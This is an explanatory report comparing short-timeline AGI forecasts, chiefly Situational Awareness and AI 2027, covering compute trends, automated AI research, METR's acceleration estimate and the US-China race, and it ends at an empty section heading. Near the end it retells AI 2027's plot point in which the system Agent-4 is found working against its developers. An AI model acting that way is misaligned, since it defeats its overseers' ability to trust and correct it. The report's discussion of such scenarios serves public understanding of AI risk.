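# Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and Other Short-Timeline AGI Scenarios Compared

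## The documents and the dates they forecast

Short-timeline AGI scenarios are forecasts in which artificial intelligence (AI) matches and then surpasses human experts within a few years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two of the best-known scenarios are Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In both, AI takes over the work of AI researchers, progress speeds up sharply, and superintelligence follows soon after. They differ on the race with China, the odds of keeping such systems under control, and what governments should do.

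### An essay and a story

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024. By his account, as reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He then founded an AGI investment fund and launched it together with the 165-page essay, so he had a financial stake in the boom he was forecasting. The essay argues that current trends lead to AGI and that AGI leads to superintelligence. Later chapters cover electricity, security, China and alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to have the goals its developers intend), and end with a forecast that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner mixes prediction with advice throughout, for example that companies should build their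 largest data centers in America or in close allied democracies.

Kokotajlo, also a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that released *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. According to the project's *About Us* page, he wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it engaging. *AI 2027* is a story in dated episodes about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains a series of increasingly capable AI systems. Late in the story, it splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The numerical forecasts are in separate supplements. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the work a prediction and "not a recommendation or exhortation".

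The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, each following from the last, until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. The plot drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the arrival of AGI. The exercise starts in the story's April 2027, when the leading company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project chose that moment because it is the last one that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Lifland made a similar distinction in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). On large questions such as misalignment and government involvement, the team tried to pick what it thought most likely, but it then had to fill in details that it considered improbable.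 For the particular goals that the AIs adopt in the story, he recalled odds of maybe 10 or 20 percent. It is therefore fairer to judge *AI 2027* by its pace and main events than by its details, many of which can be expected to be wrong.

| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | By 2027, "strikingly plausible" | 2027, the most likely single year |
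| Superintelligence | Perhaps within a year of AGI; on a slower path, by the end of the decade | Before the end of 2027, in the race ending |
| Median date for AGI | None given | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |

AGI means slightly different things in the two columns. Aschenbrenner uses it for a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians are for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar. Aschenbrenner describes his slower path in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, where he allows a year or two to automate the last, hardest parts of a researcher's job. In that scenario, research runs ten times faster by 2028, and superintelligence arrives by around 2030.

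### What "2027" meant

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is a mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Many readers took it to mean that AGI would probably exist by the end of 2027, but *AI 2027* did not claim that when it was published. That claim would require a median, the date by which a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that the event has happened, to fall by the end of 2027. The mode and median differ when a forecast has a long tail on one side. Forecasts of new technology usually have one, because a technology such as AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

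| Year AGI arrives | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 35% |
| Running total | 8% | 28% | 43% | 55% | 65% | 100% |

If no single year after 2030 gets more than 10 percent, the mode is 2027. But the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2029, and the forecaster gives a 72 percent chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027.

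Kokotajlo's median forecast changed while the team was writing AI 2027. It had been 2027 since late 2022, and the team used that date in the first draft, which it began in January 2024. In February 2025 he moved to 2028, mainly because of timeline modeling that Lifland was developing with another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic. The team considered shifting the story by about a year but didn't. The subtitle of Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland's own median for AGI was 2031. The two versions of the team's model gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he distrusted the model enough to say 2030, and he added a year for AGI. These forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which Lifland wrote after several newspapers had compared the old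 mode with newer medians and so overstated how far the team had moved. The team has revised its dates several times since.

Aschenbrenner gives no probabilities, and his wording varies. In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", later writes more firmly that "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and then adds that the error bars are large. In an addendum he argues for a skewed probability distribution with its peak in this decade, but accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the median. He expects progress to be fast in the 2020s and slow after the early 2030s, because spending on AI can grow a thousandfold only once before the size of the economy limits it, and chips can be specialized for AI only once. If AGI does not arrive during the fast period, the wait could be long.

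### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner calls his method "counting the OOMs". An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their OOMs, so he can combine different kinds of progress in one sum.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half. Better algorithms were meanwhile reducing the compute that a given level of performance requires. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI put this gain at about 0.5 OOM a year as well, for language models between 2012 and 2023. Training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms is called effective compute. From GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to 2027 the sum is:

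- training compute: 4 years × 0.5 = 2 OOMs
- algorithmic efficiency: 4 years × 0.5 = 2 OOMs
- effective compute: 2 + 2 = 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000

Situational Awareness gives a higher best guess of about 5 OOMs (a factor of 100,000), with a range of 3 to 6. Two things can make up the difference. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly 4.8 years before the end of 2027, and Aschenbrenner thought compute might grow by 3 OOMs if a company built a $100 billion cluster of chips.

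He adds a third source of gains, which he calls unhobbling. These gains come from removing limits on a trained model, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. On a set of tasks for AI agents from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the bare GPT-4 model scored 5 percent. With further training, tools and supporting software, it reached nearly 40 percent. He expected the largest gain to come from longer thinking. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, equal to a few minutes of human thought, and a model that could use millions would be doing months of work. He judged the gains from unhobbling to be roughly as large as the other two but did not measure them on the same scale.

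Situational Awareness argues that a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute could lead to AGI by comparing it with the jump from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. Those two models were 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute apart, and by its estimate, capabilities rose from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size should reach the level of an expert.

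Even if the sum is right, this last step may be wrong. Aschenbrenner's best evidence is that scores on many tests rise smoothly with effective compute. But no scaling curve shows how much compute a model needs to do a researcher's job, and the school ages he assigns to models only reflect how impressive each one seemed, a comparison he calls "highly imperfect". To run a project for weeks, a model that passes exams would also need memory, error correction and the use of a computer. These fall under unhobbling, the only part of the forecast without a number. More compute may also stop helping if training data runs out. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, while one large public crawl of the web held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to find a way around this, but he conceded "a very real chance things stall out".

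### The inputs since 2024

Trends in inputs are at least easy to check. In June 2025 Nathan Delisle audited the essay's forecasts against public data.

| Input | Forecast for 2025 | Delisle's count, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 chips of the H100 class, 0.3 gigawatts | 100,000 to 150,000 chips, about 0.15 gigawatts |
| AI investment | $300 billion | $320 billion planned by four companies, not all of it for AI |
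| AI chips produced | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
| AI's share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3 to 2.9%, including capacity under contract |
| Yearly revenue rate | $10 billion by early 2025 | Microsoft $13 billion in January, OpenAI $10 billion in June |

Investment, chips and power were on trend or close to it. The largest clusters were a third to half an order of magnitude behind, which Delisle suspected was due more to cooling, power delivery and the wiring between chips than to a shortage of chips. Revenue had passed its first milestone but seemed likely to reach the next one, $20 to 40 billion by the end of 2025, late.

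xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above the line for training compute, and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to half an OOM below it. Delisle called these estimates partly speculative. His support for the algorithmic trend is weaker than it looks because he spread the gains over too short a period. He multiplied published gains from better training methods, model designs and data to get a factor of 3.5 to 10 since GPT-4, then spread it over 15 months, which gives 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year. GPT-4 was 27 months old at the time. Over 27 months, the same factors give 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year, a little under what Aschenbrenner assumed. For unhobbling, Delisle estimated 0.56 OOM a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9 that he called heuristic.

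A second check, *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), followed in March 2026. Harris had Anthropic's AI model Claude compare the essay's claims with evidence from the web, and found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of forecast. Harris did little of the analysis by hand and later said that Delisle's audit looked more careful.

Spending figures from the market analysts at S&P Global (2026) agree with both checks so far, but their forecast for 2030 is far lower than Aschenbrenner's. The analysts put the market for AI infrastructure at $337 billion in 2025, close to the roughly $300 billion implied by his path from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026. The match is loose, since S&P Global counts what suppliers earn and he counted what buyers invest. S&P Global expects the market to grow 28 percent a year to $1.2 trillion in 2030, while he expected investment to double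 every year to $8 trillion.

Large clusters seem to have stayed behind schedule. *Situational Awareness* forecasts a single cluster with the equivalent of a million H100 chips, drawing 1 gigawatt, in about 2026. In May 2026 xAI's Colossus 1 had more than 222,000 chips and drew more than 300 megawatts, according to a blog series on the AI companies, *the anthropic trajectory* (2026). The forecast had the largest cluster reaching about that level in mid-2025. Colossus 1 may not be the largest cluster in the world, so the shortfall may be smaller.

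Revenue is the forecast people most often cite as a miss. Aschenbrenner expected one big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, to have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. Harris put the best figure in March 2026 at $60 billion. According to *the anthropic trajectory*, Anthropic was at $35 to 40 billion a year in mid-May and OpenAI at about $25 billion in April, so even their combined revenue was far below $100 billion.

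Some of this miss comes from arithmetic. Aschenbrenner extended OpenAI's revenue "very naively" from $2 billion in February 2024, doubling it every six months. Reaching $100 billion takes 5.6 doublings, or 34 months, which gives December 2026, half a year after the date he named. The same trend implies annual revenue of about $45 billion in mid-May 2026. Anthropic was one or two months behind that pace and OpenAI about four. The growth rate he assumed held up much better than the date he drew from it. At that rate, revenue would also more than double between mid-May and December.

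### The forerunner of *AI 2027*

A story offers fewer numbers to check, and Alexander introduced *AI 2027* by pointing to an earlier story, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*. Published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it is an imagined history of the next five years. Kokotajlo wrote an account of 2022, assumed that it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He meant to continue past 2026 but did not do so until *AI 2027*, which uses the same method.

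Much of it came true. He expected training runs costing over $100 million, US limits on chip exports to China, and models that improve their answers by writing notes to themselves, a technique now called chain of thought. He predicted that in 2025 companies would lose interest in ever bigger models and instead run models for longer in "bureaucracies", groups of AI agents that check one another's work. He expected the age of the AI assistant to begin in 2026.

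He discussed his wrong predictions with the journalist Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). AI propaganda did not split the internet into separate political camps, each with its own technology. The chip shortage did not ease in 2024, because new factories took longer than he had assumed. Export limits came in 2022, not 2024 as he had predicted. Agents did arrive in 2025, but he had expected companies to train them on games such as Diplomacy, and companies instead used programming, mathematics and web research. Some of his forecasts were too low. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots in 2026, and the number is in the billions.

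The most accurate predictions are about what engineers would do next with language models, and the least accurate are about politics and factories. The errors about politics matter for *AI 2027* because its second half depends heavily on what governments do. Collier suggested that people with short timelines underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, replying that chip factories were only one case and that he had not forecast a wave of robots or self-driving cars. He said that, if anything, he had been slightly too cautious about how fast people would adopt AI.

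When Collier asked how much this record should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The 2021 story had to forecast three changes correctly, from models that predict text to models that write it, then to chain of thought, then to agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but depends on more changes, including very large teams of agents, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs, and AI research that speeds itself up.

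## How automated AI research speeds itself up

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both rely on a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research finds better algorithms, which make the AI better at research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. *Situational Awareness* argues for it with rough arithmetic, and *AI 2027* uses a simulation. Both include a guess about how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the loop down.

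### A hundred million researchers

In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates how many AI researchers could run on the chips he expects companies to own by 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, those chips could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent researchers, while a leading company had a few hundred human researchers when he wrote. The AI researchers would also soon work at ten or more times human speed.

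Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times as much research labor would speed up progress only 10x, because testing ideas takes chips. He calls this limit probably the most important bottleneck. Better algorithms were already adding half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute, so ten times that pace would add five orders of magnitude in a year, about the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To reach 10x, the automated researchers would have to get ten times as much out of each chip. He expects them to try ideas on small models first, check code thoroughly before running it, and skip experiments whose results they can predict. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

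On the slower path in Situational Awareness, AI speeds up work by 1.5x to 2x in 2026/27, then speeds up progress by 3x in 2027/28 and 10x in 2028/29.

The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine learning research, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which Bradbury attributes to a lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replied that few of them work on the right problems and that they don't know the companies' unpublished methods. His reply weakens the comparison with academics, but it doesn't show how much extra labor helps when the number of chips is fixed.

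### Whether the loop can sustain itself

New ideas also get harder to find. Aschenbrenner asks whether each tenfold improvement makes the next one more or less than ten times harder. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms became 100x more efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading company grew perhaps 10x. Another 100x gain would let a company run 100x as many automated researchers on the same chips. If the 100x gain after that needs only 10x more research effort, progress accelerates.

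This leaves out experiment compute, which was growing too. If it kept pace with training compute, it also grew 100x in those four years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which labor and experiment compute matter equally, so research input grows with the square root of their product. Applied to Aschenbrenner's numbers, it gives:

- the past four years: labor × 10, compute × 100, so research input × 32
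- the next 100x improvement, on fixed chips: labor × 100, compute × 1, so research input × 10

Research input had to grow 32x to sustain the old pace of progress, but the loop supplies only 10x, so progress slows. Aschenbrenner notes that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute. Counting this effect in both periods raises the supply to 100x and the requirement to 316x. The supply still falls short, so on these assumptions his numbers do not support a self-sustaining explosion.

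Aschenbrenner's fallback argument is stronger. He argues that the first jump in labor is so large that progress could surge by many orders of magnitude before it fades. By the same formula, a million times more labor gives 1,000x more research input with no extra chips, far more than the 10x he needs. But the formula assumes that labor can replace compute over that whole range, and nobody has tested this at anything close to that scale.

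### The ladder in *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) split the intelligence explosion into steps. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or more training compute. They then divide this time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it.

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Median forecast | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next step |
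|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

The superhuman coder might speed up coding about 100 times, but it speeds up research only 5 times because people still choose the experiments and wait for them to finish. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, does the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and in many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder can already do this. They see a 55 percent chance that it falls short in a way new training environments could fix, and a 30 percent chance that closing the gap needs a scientific advance.

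If there is a gap, humans working without AI would take a median of four years to close it. At a constant 5x speedup, that falls to 0.8 years, or about ten months. But the speedup rises toward 25x as the AI improves, so the simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, less than four months. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, separately estimated 0.55 years for the same step.

The later steps take only a few months each because the multipliers grow at least as fast as the human-only times. Each human-only time is about five times the one before, while the multipliers rise fivefold, then tenfold, then eightfold. If the multipliers grew more slowly than the human-only times, each step would take longer than the last. The evidence for both series is thin. The 80 percent range for the last step's human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival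 of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The dispute over the starting date

The takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a date that comes from a separate model. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of that model. One version of the model extends METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In many of the model's runs, the horizon grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

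Suppose the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 33 months and twenty take 44, compared with 50 and 100 months at a constant rate. Even an infinite number of doublings takes only 50 months. The model therefore gives an early date for a superhuman coder almost regardless of how capable AI is today or how long a horizon such a coder needs. Titotal argued that neither the past data nor the team's reasoning justified such a curve.

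The AI 2027 team corrected some errors that titotal had found but defended the curve. They argued that an AI that can do any task a person can do has no limit on its time horizon, so the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the faster growth begins or how steep it is, and the predicted date of the superhuman coder depends on both. FutureSearch's forecasters, who made their own estimates for the other version of the model, expected it in the early 2030s.

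By August 2026 the team itself had listed this as a huge weakness of forecasts based on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, which can lead to "vastly different predictions".

### Later dates, then earlier ones

At the launch of *AI 2027*, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario. The team's forecasts then moved later, and by August 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2029. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the team's two earlier models with a single one. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team had previously modeled, largely because the team now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The new milestone was the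 Automated Coder, reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Early in 2026 the *AI 2027* team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. It later raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August 2026 it gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. The scenario places the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the coder would arrive in March 2028, and at 75 percent in about November 2027.

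The forecast dates started moving earlier again in April 2026. By August, the median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The team also had a new method that didn't require time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at AI companies 2x as fast at coding, and that the gain above 1x was doubling every five months. An Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20x. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

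In November the team changed its forecast much more. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They defined a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

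### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. In its report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,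 2026) reports that adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and Lifland and his coauthors converted this into a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Their figure follows if the causes multiply, because a total speedup of 2x then splits into about 1.7x from AI (2^0.8) and about 1.15x from everything else. With the same 80 percent share, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x becomes roughly 1.2x to 2.4x from AI.

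The team estimates that a 1.7x speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, there was less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. In December 2025 the team had moved its dates later, mainly because it assumed smaller early speedups, and METR's estimate suggests that this was a mistake.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
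|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research skill continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The first date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2x speedup in May 2026.

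### From staff productivity to faster progress

A 1.7x speedup of overall progress is much more than a 1.7x gain in staff productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why. Researchers improve algorithms, which are only one source of progress, and they need compute as well as labor to do so. With Aschenbrenner's equal shares for compute and algorithms, and her formula for research input, the calculation is:

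- a normal year: 0.5 OOM from training compute + 0.5 from algorithms = 1 OOM
- a year at 1.7x: 0.5 OOM from training compute + 1.2 from algorithms = 1.7 OOMs
- speedup of algorithmic progress: 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4x
- speedup of labor, if experiment compute stays on trend: 2.4² ≈ 6x

For a full doubling of progress, Cotra estimates 4x to 9x, or perhaps 10x after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported 12x in October.

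Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts gains of this size. The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. He calculates that even at 7x, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its AI models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a labor speedup of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only about 1.1x. But the survey measured the newest AI against GPT-5.2, so it leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided.

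His other objection is that faster growth in experiment compute could explain part of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but not growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model he cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself speed up progress by 1.24x. He expects the extra experiment compute to matter about as much as AI's contribution to labor. If the two contributed equally to a doubling of the pace of progress, AI would account for a 1.4x speedup.

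The report also bears on Aschenbrenner's compute bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the result as evidence against the view that compute strictly limits progress, because extra labor roughly doubled progress. This evidence is weaker if Anthropic also expanded its experiment compute. Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later.

Aschenbrenner's slower path, with a speedup of 1.5x to 2x in 2026/27, fits the November estimate of 1.7x surprisingly well. It also nearly fits Tadepalli's side of the argument. However, Aschenbrenner applied his figures to "work", and if he meant staff productivity, a 1.7x speedup of overall progress is well ahead of his schedule. His next figure to test is 3x in 2027/28.

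### How good AI is at research

The loop also requires AI to get better at deciding what to try, a skill known as research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data, with at least two experts on each. Participants designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder did the programming for all of them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

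The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less compute (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is close to a direct test of Aschenbrenner's claim that AI researchers could use compute ten times more effectively. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before. At the faster rate, they would reach ten times in a little over six months.

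But the models' final scores doubled at a steady rate throughout the period, about every 14.6 months, so models are reaching an expert's result much sooner without surpassing it by a correspondingly larger margin. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and they supplied the question each time. Putting their trend into the AI Futures Model moves its median for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, but only if the skill carries over to research at the leading companies.

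Epoch AI's tests, based on its own staff's work, leave more for the model to decide. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models averaged 65 percent on tasks such as planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but no model met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

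Epoch's staff do not train frontier models, so the test doesn't show how far Anthropic can automate its own research. It suggests that AI is weakest where nobody has specified the problem, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. A company could speed up its research a great deal while people still choose the questions, as they do at the superhuman coder stage of *AI 2027*, but the larger multipliers begin when AI chooses them too.

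## Competition with China and the theft of AI models

When AI research speeds up, a lead of a few months turns into a much larger gap in capability. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both predict that the United States and China will treat that gap as a military matter, and that China will try to close it by stealing from American labs. *Situational Awareness* argues that safety depends on a large American lead, while in *AI 2027* the fear of losing a small lead pushes people into unsafe decisions.

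### The argument for a large lead

Aschenbrenner begins with the military value of superintelligence. He uses the Gulf War to show what a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology can do. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in a few years. The leader might even be able to disarm a nuclear power, using better sensors to find its submarines, tiny drones to sabotage its launchers and missile defenses to stop any remaining missiles.

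*Situational Awareness* argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of months could be enough for a decisive military advantage. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a missile shield would take time to build. For leads that short, the essay relies mainly on hacking, along with engineered pathogens and swarms of small drones.

His next premise is that China can catch up if it can "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He judged Chinese chips good enough, even at two to three times the cost of Nvidia's for the same performance. Tripling the manufacturing cost would add at most 24 percent to the total cost of a data center, because by his figures manufacturing accounts for under 20 percent of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 percent of a data center's cost. He expected electricity to be the main constraint, and China had added about as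 much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to have far better algorithms than Chinese ones, an advantage equivalent to a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, unless China stole their methods. Some people doubt that stolen methods would help without the practical experience behind them. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese companies already knew how to run large training runs, and that someone could explain the missing recipe in an hour-long call.

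*Situational Awareness* calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because countries would be too tempted to break out of it. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A treaty to hold back superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to cheat would gain a decisive advantage.

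Situational Awareness therefore treats a lead as the only source of safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, and still be ahead. With a lead of two months, the same pause would put it four months behind, so it would almost certainly not pause. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

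The deal depends on China accepting defeat peacefully. If superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, a country about to fall behind for good has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centers first. He acknowledges that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous". He proposes the deal partly to prevent such an attack, but doesn't estimate how likely China is to accept the deal.

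### A government project by 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner did not think private companies could protect such a lead, and he forecast a government project. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he expects the mood in Washington to shift in its favor around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading companies.

Situational Awareness says the government project need not mean nationalization and compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The AI companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

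In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives three main reasons for a government AGI project. Only a government can keep out the spies of another major government. No chief executive should have sole command of what amounts to a weapon. And competing companies would struggle to agree on slowing down, even if their lead gave them time to. He doubts that regulation could keep up with a situation that changes every week, though he isn't confident that a government project would be competent either. He presents this mainly as a prediction that the project will happen, leaving open when it will start and how well it will be run.

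### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, China's leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese leadership then begins to nationalize AI research. It directs more than 80 percent of new chips to a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where the best researchers will eventually live and work.

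In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence expects to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's model weights, so the leadership decides to wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1. By early 2027 Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February China steals it. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to copy a 2.5-terabyte file, 100 gigabytes from each of 25 servers, in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks.

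In AI 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August. DeepCent's AIs speed up algorithmic research 10x, as OpenBrain's did in June, while OpenBrain's now speed it up 25x. At these rates, two months of research produces as much progress as 20 to 50 months at the human pace. China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats are unsuccessful.

Then OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent could take the lead during a pause. The story's two endings branch from their decision.

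### Weights and secrets

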